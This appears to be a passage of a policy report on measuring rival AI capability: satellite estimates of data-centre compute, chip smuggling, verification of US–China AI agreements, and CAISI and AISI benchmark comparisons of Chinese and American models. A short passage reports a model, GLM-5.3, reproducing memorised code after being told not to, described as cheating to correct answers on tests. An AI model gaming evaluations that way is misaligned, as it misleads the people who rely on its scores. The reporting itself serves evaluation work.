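IT power is the power the computers use. The cooling overhead allows for heat from other equipment, such as lighting. For chips other than Nvidia's, the factor of 1.74 adds the power for the rest of each server and the network.

Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is a good example because most of the evidence comes from outside. Builders began clearing the land in October 2023, and three buildings were running by August 2026. Analysts worked out when each building started running partly from satellite pictures, where coloured smears on the fans suggested that the blades were turning. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates the IT power at 170 megawatts (MW) and the compute at 81,000 H100-equivalents. In the figures ChinaTalk uses, Huawei's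 Ascend 910C chip equals about 0.77 of an H100, so the site would hold about 105,000 chips if all were 910Cs. It probably has some older 910Bs too, which equal about 0.34 of an H100 each, so the total would be higher.

Estimating what the site could train takes further assumptions. Suppose Huawei gave the whole site to one model for 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, and the chips averaged 35% of their top speed because they spent much of the time waiting for data. The Ascend 910 chips do 8-bit arithmetic only with whole numbers, which suits running a model better than training one. Training would therefore probably use 16-bit arithmetic, at half the speed, or about 8 × 10¹⁹ operations a second for the site:

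8 × 10¹⁹ × 0.35 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁶ operations

Epoch AI expects 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The table applies that factor and a plausible range for the chips' average speed.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| IT power | 121 MW | 170 MW | 238 MW |
| H100-equivalents | 58,000 | 81,000 | 113,000 |
| Average speed, as a share of top speed | 20% | 35% | 50% |
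| Operations in 90 days | 0.9 × 10²⁶ | 2.2 × 10²⁶ | 4.4 × 10²⁶ |

The high estimate is about five times the low one, which is precise enough for some purposes. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) puts SpaceX's data centre in Memphis, the world's largest, at 1.1 million H100-equivalents, 14 times as many as Horinger. The Memphis centre's Nvidia chips can also train with 8-bit arithmetic, so it could do about 27 times as much training as Horinger if its three users devoted all of its capacity to one model.

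The cooling method has passed some checks. At a Google site in Omaha, seven cooling towers, each with two 5.5-metre fans, gave an estimate of 210.5 MW, almost exactly the capacity in a permit. The match is weaker evidence because Epoch AI had adjusted its model using reference data of this kind. Misidentifying the equipment can also cause large errors. Epoch AI once calculated an impossible 1.5 gigawatts (GW) for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin because it had mistaken the building's air-cooled condensers for cooling towers.

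Company accounts provide a more independent check. Before selling shares to the public, SpaceX disclosed that its first cluster at Colossus 2 had about 110,000 Nvidia processors using 210 MW. A satellite image from September 2025 had shown 121 chillers, enough to cool about 200 MW of equipment.

### Inflated announcements and empty buildings

Satellite pictures are useful for exposing premature announcements. Elon Musk announced in early 2026 that Colossus 2 had reached 1 GW, but a satellite picture at the time showed cooling for only about 350 MW, according to 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*. By mid-June the site had an estimated 946 MW. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes a similar case in the United Arab Emirates. In April 2025 the builder Khazna announced that it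 had completed the steel structures of its Ajman data centre. A picture from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August.

A state could also build an empty data centre as a bluff. Epoch AI estimates that each gigawatt of IT power costs $12 billion for land, building and utilities and $26 billion for computers, so a shell with working fans would cost about a third as much as a working data centre. Satellites that measure heat could make this bluff harder. HotSat-2, launched in March 2026, can pick out features 3.5 metres across. The state could install heaters in place of chips, but it would also have to pay for the electricity to run them.

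### Smuggled, rented and scattered chips

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, about a third of China's total, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. This combines two estimates:

- Indictments and press investigations allege that smugglers diverted almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. After discounting doubtful allegations and adding an allowance for undetected smuggling, the researchers get 530,000. They assume that between 10% and 80% of smuggling comes to light.
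- Multiplying the number of sellers in China's grey market by the number of chips each handles, and allowing for other routes, gives 700,000.

The combined range is narrower than either of the two ranges it is based on. The true uncertainty is probably larger than the combined range indicates, because the two ranges draw on some of the same cases and news reports and their errors are therefore likely to be related.

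Analysts can also look for records that should match but do not. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia found equipment equivalent to about 86,000 when it checked Megaspeed's sites. These gaps do not prove that chips were diverted, since customs offices can classify goods differently and a company may keep chips in storage. But documented cases probably miss much of the trade. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, examined six months of government records and concluded that its findings almost certainly understate the number of diverted chips.

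Chinese companies can also use chips that never enter China. In December 2025 Tencent made a $1.2 billion deal for access to 15,000 Nvidia B200s at a Japanese cloud provider, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Those chips provide nearly half as much compute as Horinger. ChinaTalk thinks network delays probably prevent Chinese companies from using rented chips for large training runs, but the Carnegie Endowment reports that Alibaba and ByteDance already train their latest models in Southeast Asia.

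A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 may make this rental easier to track. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if they know it will give companies from China or certain other countries access to more than a set amount of computing power. The limit equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). It applies to the combined total for linked data centres, so an operator cannot avoid it by splitting work between them. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that exporters must also keep records of how the data centre checks who owns its customers. A well-hidden front company could still pass those checks. Operators already above the limit have 90 days to get a licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements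 On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

Small sites are easy to miss. Epoch AI estimates that its database covers 46% of the world's AI compute, with a range of 30% to 79%, and many unlisted sites are probably below 100 MW. Some Amazon buildings can hold tens of thousands of chips without any obvious fans outside. Analysts may also find a site without learning who uses it. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) describes a Chinese campus with 1.5 times the compute of Horinger, but identifies ByteDance only as "possibly" the owner and user of the chips.

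### Falling costs and small models

The same chips can do more each year. In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given AI benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year, while *The Price of Progress* (2025) put the fall at five- to tenfold. At the faster rate, work that costs $13 million today would cost $1 million in a year and about $77,000 in two. These figures are for running models, and training costs may fall more slowly. But a government that knows exactly how many chips its rival has could badly underestimate what the rival will do with them next year.

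The H100-equivalent is also a poor measure of how well chips run models, because that depends heavily on memory. Nvidia's H20, designed for the Chinese market, has about 15% of the H200's arithmetic power, yet ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than an H100 for running models. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold.

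Compute limits who can train a leading model from scratch. If all of a country's chips can do 10²⁶ operations in three months, the country cannot train a model that needs 10²⁷ in that time, whatever its leaders announce. It might still steal such a model, or use distillation, which means training its own model on a stronger one's outputs.

Drones need far less compute. Training a drone's target-recognition software might take 10²¹ operations, a high estimate for a program that has to run on a small onboard chip. A single server with eight H100s could do that in about four days, and satellites would not detect it. Language models are also becoming easier to run on less powerful hardware. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that fit on a consumer graphics card trail the leading models by a year or less.

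### Ways to check an agreement

All these methods work without the rival's help. Two governments that agreed to limit AI could also let each other check compliance, as far as secrecy allows. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) reports that Soviet objections to on-site inspection held up nuclear arms control, so the agreements of the early 1970s relied on satellites and other remote methods. In the 1990s the American drug industry lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared losing trade secrets. The paper therefore recommends inspecting only the largest AI clusters, starting with trials.

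| Method | What it could prove | Secrets at risk | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations of sites, chips and large training runs | Little alone, but inspectors need a list to check | Locations and investment plans | Possible now |
| On-site inspection and cameras | The declared chips are present and stay there | Building layout, security, suppliers | Mostly existing equipment, but governments must agree to access |
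| Chip-level records | Which model a given chip worked on | Timing and size of projects | Needs secure chips or add-on devices |
| Checks of training logs | The declared training produced the declared model | Data, methods and the model itself | Research stage for the largest models |
| Tests that reveal one fact | For example, that training stayed below a limit | Very little, unless the device has a flaw | Furthest from use at this scale |

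Declarations are useful partly because a false one has to be believable. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) gives an example of an implausible one, in which a company claims to spend $1 billion of compute on weather simulations. The United States could also get some information about other countries through its own companies, though this would help much less with military sites in China. Weijers, Veld and Baker studied 775 data-centre projects outside the United States and found that American companies operate 48% of them by value.

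Inspection can begin with the data centre's building and chips rather than its software. Monitors can watch every entrance so that nobody moves chips in or out unseen, a technique that American and Soviet inspectors used at missile factories. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates this as highly feasible within two years, since existing fences and cameras would probably be enough if both sides could monitor them. Inspectors could also compare the building with its plans, as nuclear inspectors do, to check for hidden rooms full of chips.

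Chip-level records would show what the chips had been used for. In a 2023 proposal by the researcher Yonadav Shavit, each chip occasionally saves a fingerprint, a short code calculated from the model it is training. Inspectors then collect a random sample of chips, and the developer has to produce training logs that account for the fingerprints. If 5% of Horinger's chips held traces of a banned model, a random sample of only 60 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). But inspectors can only sample chips they know about, so they would miss a secret site full of smuggled ones. Tracking every chip from the factory onwards would help account for new chips, but not for those already missing.

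To check a training log, inspectors would rerun short, randomly chosen parts of the training and compare the results with the log. They would need the developer's data and model, which few companies would hand to a rival government. Even if the log is accurate, small differences between computers may keep the results from matching exactly, and a developer could try to hide cheating within the margin of error that inspectors allow.

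A sealed device could read the confidential records and report only whether the training had stayed below the agreed limit, without handing the data to inspectors. Nuclear researchers have built similar devices to confirm that a container holds weapons material without revealing the weapon's design. Cryptographers can prove a statement about a calculation while keeping its contents secret, but doing this for a very large training run would take an enormous amount of extra computing. China and the United States would also have reason to distrust each other's monitoring hardware, such as a chip designed in America or one from Huawei.

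Insiders may be the best source of information when developers spread training over many small sites. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that whistleblower programmes and chip tracking would still work in that case. Pasechnik, a whistleblower, exposed the Soviet biological weapons programme, but only after many years.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Armed forces can also adopt confidence-building measures, which make it less likely that one side will misread the other but do not limit weapons. Cold War examples include hotlines, advance notice of missile tests, and a 1972 agreement on how American and Soviet ships should behave when they met. For AI, a navy could give notice before testing unmanned ships near a rival's forces, or call to explain that a drone had malfunctioned. A false explanation is as easy to give as a true one, so such a call works best when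 both sides want to avoid an accidental clash.

In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. It was the first time China had said this, according to KIOS's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024).

Talks resumed under President Trump. Before his September 2026 summit with Xi in Washington, American officials wanted to discuss cooperating to monitor AI-directed cyberattacks, Chen reported for Reuters. The summit produced a channel for communicating about AI incidents, plans for an AI dialogue in November, and a promise to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between the two militaries. CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* that China's one-page statement had few details. Trump said that the United States was at least a year ahead and added, "I'm not looking to open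 it up."

The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military AI. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (The Straits Times) quotes him as saying first that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and later that no "major military operation" should begin without a human involved. The second version would allow an autonomous drone to choose its target in a small engagement.

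China's official news agency gave a vaguer account. As quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi said the countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control", with no mention of armed forces. Reports of the military agreement rely on what Bessent said on television. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has publicly explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would monitor compliance.

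*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recommends a modest exchange of technical practices on shared dangers such as cyberattacks and unreliable AI, and advises against seeking an arms-control deal at this stage. Such an exchange needs no verification, because each side can test the advice itself. It also gives neither side much information about the other's weapons.

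### Whether AI agreements can be verified

Whether anyone can verify an AI agreement depends on what it limits. Sceptics argue that verification is impossible because software is invisible and easy to copy. Supporters of compute-based agreements reply that the largest models depend on chips and power stations, which are visible and hard to copy.

A ban on training runs above 10²⁸ operations would be fairly easy to monitor. On the assumptions used for Horinger, such a run would occupy all of Colossus 2 for about five months, and a state would struggle to hide a site of that size. A limit of 10²⁶ would be much harder to enforce, because half of Horinger could do that much training in 90 days and a state could spread the work over several smaller sites. Estimates of smuggled chips alone range from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents, a gap equal to the computing capacity of 16 Horingers.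 Outside observers could not rule out a violation, so the agreement would need inspectors, chip tracking and informants.

A limit on training compute that is easy to verify today may also become hard to verify. If better methods cut the compute needed to train a given model to a third each year, a model that takes 10²⁸ operations today would take about 1.2 × 10²⁶ in four years. The two governments would have to keep lowering the limit to control the same capability, and violations would become easier to hide.

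Monitoring compute does not help verify a promise to keep humans involved in military decisions, because whether a drone needs an officer's approval may depend on one software setting that its owner can change in seconds. Even an inspector in the command post could not easily tell whether the officer had weighed the decision or simply approved every strike the software recommended.

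## Government tests of commercial AI models

A government can estimate how large a model a rival could train by counting the rival's chips, but someone has to run the model and set it tasks to find out how good it is. Governments can often do this with commercial models, because companies want foreigners to use them. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests these models. Its British counterpart is the AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in 2023.

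### Getting hold of a model

Open-weight models are the easiest to obtain because anyone can download the trained parameters. Zhipu, which calls itself Z.ai outside China, released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and CAISI (2026) finished testing it 22 days later. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, its staff downloaded the model from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, and ran it on cloud servers they controlled instead of using Z.ai's online service.

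The choice matters because a customer of an online service cannot see which model is answering. In September 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, of passing some of their users' requests to its Claude models, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US*. If the accusation is true, a government that tested those services could have measured an American model by mistake.

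Testers who rely on downloaded weights have to wait for the developer to publish them. Z.ai held back the weights of its next model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, about ten days before it planned to publish the weights. American and British testers examined the model in the meantime, but how it was hosted limited the tests they could run. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) bases the model's overall cyber score on a single benchmark of 41 tasks.

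The strongest American models are closed, meaning the developer keeps the weights and customers use the model over the internet. Governments test these models mainly through voluntary agreements, which a company can leave at any time. In August 2024 CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after their release. Britain's AISI also gets models before launch, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*. Companies can give testers access that customers don't get. When CAISI compared GLM-5.2 with American models, it used versions of the American models without their outer safety filters, so that refusals would not lower their scores.

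The European Union can compel companies to cooperate. Since 2 August 2026 its AI Act has allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models on the European market, demand technical access to them, and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But Article 2 of the Act excludes AI systems that serve exclusively military, defence or national security purposes. The Commission could examine the DeepSeek model that European companies use, but not a version that the PLA had adapted for itself. Its powers also do not cover models never offered in Europe.

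A Chinese testing institute has less access to American models than CAISI does. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in China, and a tester who reached their models through an intermediary would face the safety filters that CAISI can have the companies turn off. The resulting refusals would make the models look worse at hacking than they are.

No government can test a model that a foreign company or army keeps to itself, unless it steals a copy.

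### CAISI's test of DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and published the results on 1 May. It was the most capable Chinese model CAISI had evaluated up to then. The test used nine benchmarks in five domains. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that testers score the same way for every model. The table compares DeepSeek with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

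| Domain | Benchmark | Task | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hard hacking puzzles | 71% | 46% | 32% (partly estimated) |
| Software | SWE-Bench Verified | Fix faults in real software | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| Software | PortBench (held out) | Rewrite a program in another programming language | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| Science | FrontierScience | Olympiad and research problems | 79% | 72% | 74% |
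| Science | GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level multiple choice | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 (held out) | Work out the rule behind a puzzle | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | Competition problems | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | Competition problems | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | Competition problems | 99% | 94% | 96% |
| **Overall score** | | | **1260** | **999** | **800** |

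CAISI chose the nine benchmarks before it saw any results, so it could not drop the ones on which DeepSeek did well. Two of them, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, were held-out benchmarks, whose questions are kept private so that developers cannot train on them. CAISI wrote PortBench itself. The ARC Prize Foundation runs ARC-AGI-2 and may have shown the questions to a few outsiders. CAISI also gave every model the same limit on how much text it could read and write on each task.

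CAISI then checked that it was running the model properly by reproducing the score DeepSeek reported on GPQA-Diamond. A much lower score would have suggested a mistake in CAISI's settings. The check is weaker evidence that the setup was right for software and hacking tasks, because those require a model to use tools over many steps, while each GPQA-Diamond question needs only a single answer.

### From test scores to odds

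To combine nine different tests into one score, CAISI borrowed item response theory from educational testing. Examiners use it to estimate how able each student is and how hard each question is from the same set of results. CAISI treated the AI models as students, and used the simplest version of the formula:

p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here θ is the model's ability, δ is the difficulty of the task, and p is the probability that the model solves it. A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. A computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the recorded successes and failures.

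A model's odds of success, p/(1 − p), are e^(θ − δ), where θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. When two models try the same task, the difficulty cancels out, so the stronger model's odds are e^(θ₁ − θ₂) times the weaker one's. CAISI reports ability on a scale like chess Elo ratings, with every 200-point increase tripling the odds.

GPT-5.5 leads DeepSeek V4 by 1260 − 800 = 460 points, which multiplies the odds by

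3^(460/200) = 3^2.3 ≈ 12.5

If DeepSeek solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1. GPT-5.5's odds are then 12.5 to 1, so it solves the task 12.5/13.5 = 93% of the time. On a task that DeepSeek solves 10% of the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed 58% of the time. On one that DeepSeek solves 90% of the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed 99% of the time, so the same lead is much harder to see on easy tasks than on hard ones.

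CAISI gives each score a margin of plus or minus 28 points. If the errors in the two scores are independent, the lead is between about 420 and 500 points, and the odds are 10 to 16 times as high. The margin accounts for chance but not for the choice of benchmarks, which matters more. DeepSeek scored higher than Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests, although its overall score is 199 points lower. A formula that assigns each model a single ability cannot represent this. The ranking of American models also varies by subject. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra leads Epoch AI's general index but trails Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on software.

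CAISI gave the five domains equal weight, so the table's only hacking and abstract reasoning tests counted for two-fifths of the total. DeepSeek's 32% on the hacking test is also partly an estimate, because CAISI ran only some of the 285 puzzles and used the formula to estimate the rest. That estimate is accurate only if DeepSeek is about as good at the missing puzzles as its other results imply.

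### Why DeepSeek's own figures looked better

On the benchmarks in DeepSeek's technical report, V4 was about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old, but on CAISI's benchmarks it performed like GPT-5, which was about eight months old. DeepSeek's claim that V4 matched the newest American models was inflated, though CAISI did not find that any of DeepSeek's reported scores were false.

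The choice of benchmarks could account for the whole difference. On six of CAISI's nine tests, DeepSeek's simple average is 87.8% and Opus 4.6's is 87.2%. On the other three (CTF-Archive-Diamond, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2), none of which featured in DeepSeek's report, Opus leads by 56% to 41%. The omission may not have been deliberate, since DeepSeek had no access to PortBench. CAISI's chart of benchmarks missing from DeepSeek's report was also selective, showing only ones on which DeepSeek lagged.

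Moonshot's figures for Kimi K3 follow the same pattern. The model beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19, according to scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* A week later, UK AISI and CAISI reported that Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target program in 41 attempts to exploit flaws in browser software. The best models succeeded in 20 on average. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that GLM-5.3 beat Anthropic's Mythos 5 on one hacking benchmark, by 84.5% to 83.8%, and lost on another, by 54.4% to 78.0%, so a company could accurately report either result and leave out the other.

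Contamination is a second possible cause. A contaminated model has seen the test questions or their answers in training, so it reproduces a solution instead of working one out. The security company Irregular found GLM-5.3 reproducing computer code from memory after being told not to. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that memorized code contributed to about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, and that closed models also reproduced code from memory.

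Contamination would explain DeepSeek's poor results on the two held-out benchmarks, but not its low score on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which CAISI built from puzzles on a university's hacking platform. Chinese models can also do well on new material. In November 2026 the Israeli company A Security built web applications with planted flaws that no model could have trained on. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws in every run, the best result, and GLM-5.3 found 86%, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*. They matched or beat five models from Google, xAI and OpenAI, but the comparison did not include Anthropic's models. Each application had 14 flaws, so the two Chinese models' scores differ by only one flaw.

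The test setup can also change a score. CAISI's results on SWE-Bench Verified tend to be lower than other testers', probably because it gives models different instructions, simpler tools and a smaller budget. When it tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics, leaving out a prompt that Z.ai recommended lowered the scores by 5–10%. CAISI's own scores for the same model can also vary. Its report gave GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4% on the browser benchmark, while the joint assessment of Kimi K3 gave GLM-5.2 a score of 24%. Because CAISI used one setup for all the models, the setup could explain DeepSeek's deficit only if it suited American models better. This is possible, since a developer may train a model to work with particular tools, but the effect would have to be large to turn a gap of two months into one of eight.

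Two months later, Z.ai made a similar claim, placing GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found that the model was well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. To check such claims, a government therefore needs some tests of its own that the company has never seen, and has to replace them once the questions leak.

### How many months behind

CAISI concluded in May 2026 that American models tend to lead Chinese ones by about eight months. Its chart appears to show the gap widening, and The Decoder interpreted it that way in *China is falling behind in the AI race*. By contrast, the article said, the gap had stayed fairly constant on an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models.

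Some of the disagreement may come from measuring the gap in months rather than points. By CAISI's scores, the best American models gained about 460 points in the roughly eight months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. If they had advanced half as fast, a Chinese model eight months behind would have trailed by only 230 points. If both countries speed up together, the difference in ability grows even though the lag in months stays the same.

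Any trend also depends on the starting date chosen, because Chinese progress comes in jumps. When CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, it found only a modest improvement over DeepSeek V3.1, the best Chinese model in its previous round of tests. Much larger improvements came between April and August 2026.

In July 2026 the British institute AISI reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that open-weight models were catching up with closed ones in hacking ability. In practice, this meant comparing Chinese models with American ones. On 70 short tasks, ranging from novice to expert level, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 performed like closed models released four months earlier. It was nearly seven months behind in simulated attacks on company networks, one of which had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. In most of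 2025 the lag had been six to ten months. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it has fewer of those tests, and thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it did not tune its setup to them.

CAISI's figures for GLM-5.2 agree with AISI's on hacking but are higher overall. Estimates differ for GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August. CAISI estimated that it lags by about four months in hacking, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Barry, writing for Epoch AI, estimates six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

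| Chinese model | Measured by | Subject | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | CAISI | Five domains | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI | Short hacking tasks | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | CAISI | Overall | 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Hacking | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI | Short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI | Simulated network attacks | Nearly 7 months |
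| GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | CAISI, in The Straits Times | Hacking | About 4 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Barry | Hacking | 6–7 months |

The difference of two or three months between the estimates of GLM-5.3's lag matters because it determines whether the model had caught up with a large jump in hacking ability. A four-month lag in August would put GLM-5.3 level with the leading models of April, when AISI saw one of the largest jumps it had recorded, with Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. If the lag was six or seven months, GLM-5.3 had only reached the level of January or February, before that jump.

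The fall in CAISI's overall figure, from eight months in May to six in July, is also hard to interpret. The published results for GLM-5.2 do not include ARC-AGI-2, on which DeepSeek had done badly, and CAISI had added a new hacking benchmark. Chinese models probably did improve, but part of the fall could come from the different mix of tests.

Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. On its general index, open-weight models trailed closed ones by an average of four months in early 2026. The newest figures are less favourable to China. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, puts the lag at up to nine months and reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scores 65 on the Artificial Analysis index, while Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 47. Artificial Analysis had changed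 its method, so these scores are not comparable with earlier ones. Ahmed also presents Epoch AI's estimate for hacking as if it covered AI in general.

All these lags are measured between public releases, which makes Chinese companies look closer to American ones than they are. *GLM-5.3*, in the AI research newsletter Interconnects, argues that Z.ai probably releases a model within days of finishing it, while OpenAI and Anthropic take months. If an American company finishes a model in January and releases it in May, and a Chinese company finishes an equally good one in August and releases it at once, the lag between releases is three months, but the Chinese company reached that level seven months later. The blogger thezvi, in *GLM-5.2 Is The New Best Open Model*, accepts a lag of four to seven months for GLM-5.2 only if it is measured by release dates and excludes models like Mythos, which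 Anthropic had offered only to selected organisations.

Other reports give the gap as a percentage. Stanford University's AI Index put it at 2.7% in March 2026 and said it had "effectively closed", according to Business Today (2026). The Chinese state newspaper China Daily put it at about 3% in October in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). A percentage of a score means little if the scale has no natural zero. On CAISI's scale, for example, DeepSeek V4 is 37% below GPT-5.5, but adding 1,000 points to every model's score would cut that to 20% without changing any prediction about which tasks the models can solve.

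Rankings also go out of date quickly. Kimi K3 was third on the Artificial Analysis index in July 2026 but fell to ninth by September because other companies had released better models.

Critics have reason to watch for political bias at CAISI, because President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate Chinese models and it is also the government's main point of contact for the American AI industry. When it published its first DeepSeek tests in September 2025, the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the report made clear that "American AI dominates", according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. Not all of CAISI's results have favoured the United States. It found DeepSeek V4 cheaper to use than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, and in its assessment of 17 September 2026 it called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight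 model for hacking (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). Its agreement with AISI on GLM-5.2 is also some evidence against bias, although the two institutes work together and so are not fully independent.

### What distillation does to a score

Chinese developers may have used distillation, training their models on the outputs of American ones, to gain some of the ability that these tests measure. On 8 September 2026 the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious, and targeted distillation activities". The Chinese government rejected the accusation, said that many AI companies use the technique, and accused the United States of seeking a monopoly. The Korea Times quoted Lizzi Lee, an analyst at the Asia Society, as saying that the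 allegations were still contested. She noted that the agencies had accused the companies of using unauthorised access to extract restricted capabilities, a more specific charge than ordinary distillation.

Public evidence about particular models is thin. Researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested that GLM-5.2 might be an "illegal distillation" of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Z.ai did not reply to a request for comment. thezvi assumes that the model was distilled from Claude. Interconnects doubts that distillation explains how Chinese companies keep up, and gives more weight to their quick releases.

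A distilled model's score is a real measure of what it can do. If GLM-5.2 learned from Claude how to find flaws in software, it can still find them, and a government planning its defences should take the score at face value. The score is a much poorer guide to what Chinese developers could achieve alone. If they depend on American models, they can't copy an ability until an American company has released it, and they would fall further behind if American companies blocked their access or kept the best models private. Otherwise, such measures would make little difference.

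The lag after a crackdown on distillation should help show which is true. Ahmed lists such a crackdown, export controls and the immaturity of Chinese chips as reasons why Chinese companies may be falling behind. Because all three are happening at once, nobody can yet say how much each contributed.

Distillation could also leave gaps in a model's abilities. The headline of The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* offers this as a possible reason the model failed to complete browser exploits. This is plausible because American companies block most answers about attack code, so a model trained on their models' answers would get few examples of it. But Z.ai overcame a similar weakness within two months. According to its model page, *GLM-5.3*, the new version more than doubled GLM-5.2's scores on exploitation benchmarks. Z.ai kept the same base model and improved it only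 through post-training, the later stage that teaches a model particular skills. Nobody outside the company knows whether that training used outputs from American models.

### From a lag in months to military strength

CAISI's benchmarks cover hacking puzzles and programming, but not military tasks such as recognising a vehicle in an infrared image or planning ammunition supplies while radios are jammed. They also test large language models, whereas a drone usually carries a small vision model trained by its maker on military images. China could be eight months behind in large language models and still be level or ahead in vision models for drones.

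Armed forces seldom use the newest model. Suppose American companies are eight months ahead of Chinese ones, but the US military takes 24 months to approve and install a model and the PLA takes 12. The PLA would then have the better model in service, equivalent to an American model 20 months behind the frontier (the eight-month lag plus 12 months of installation), while American units would be using one 24 months behind. These installation times are invented, but they show why a government needs to know how quickly a rival adopts models as well as how good they are.

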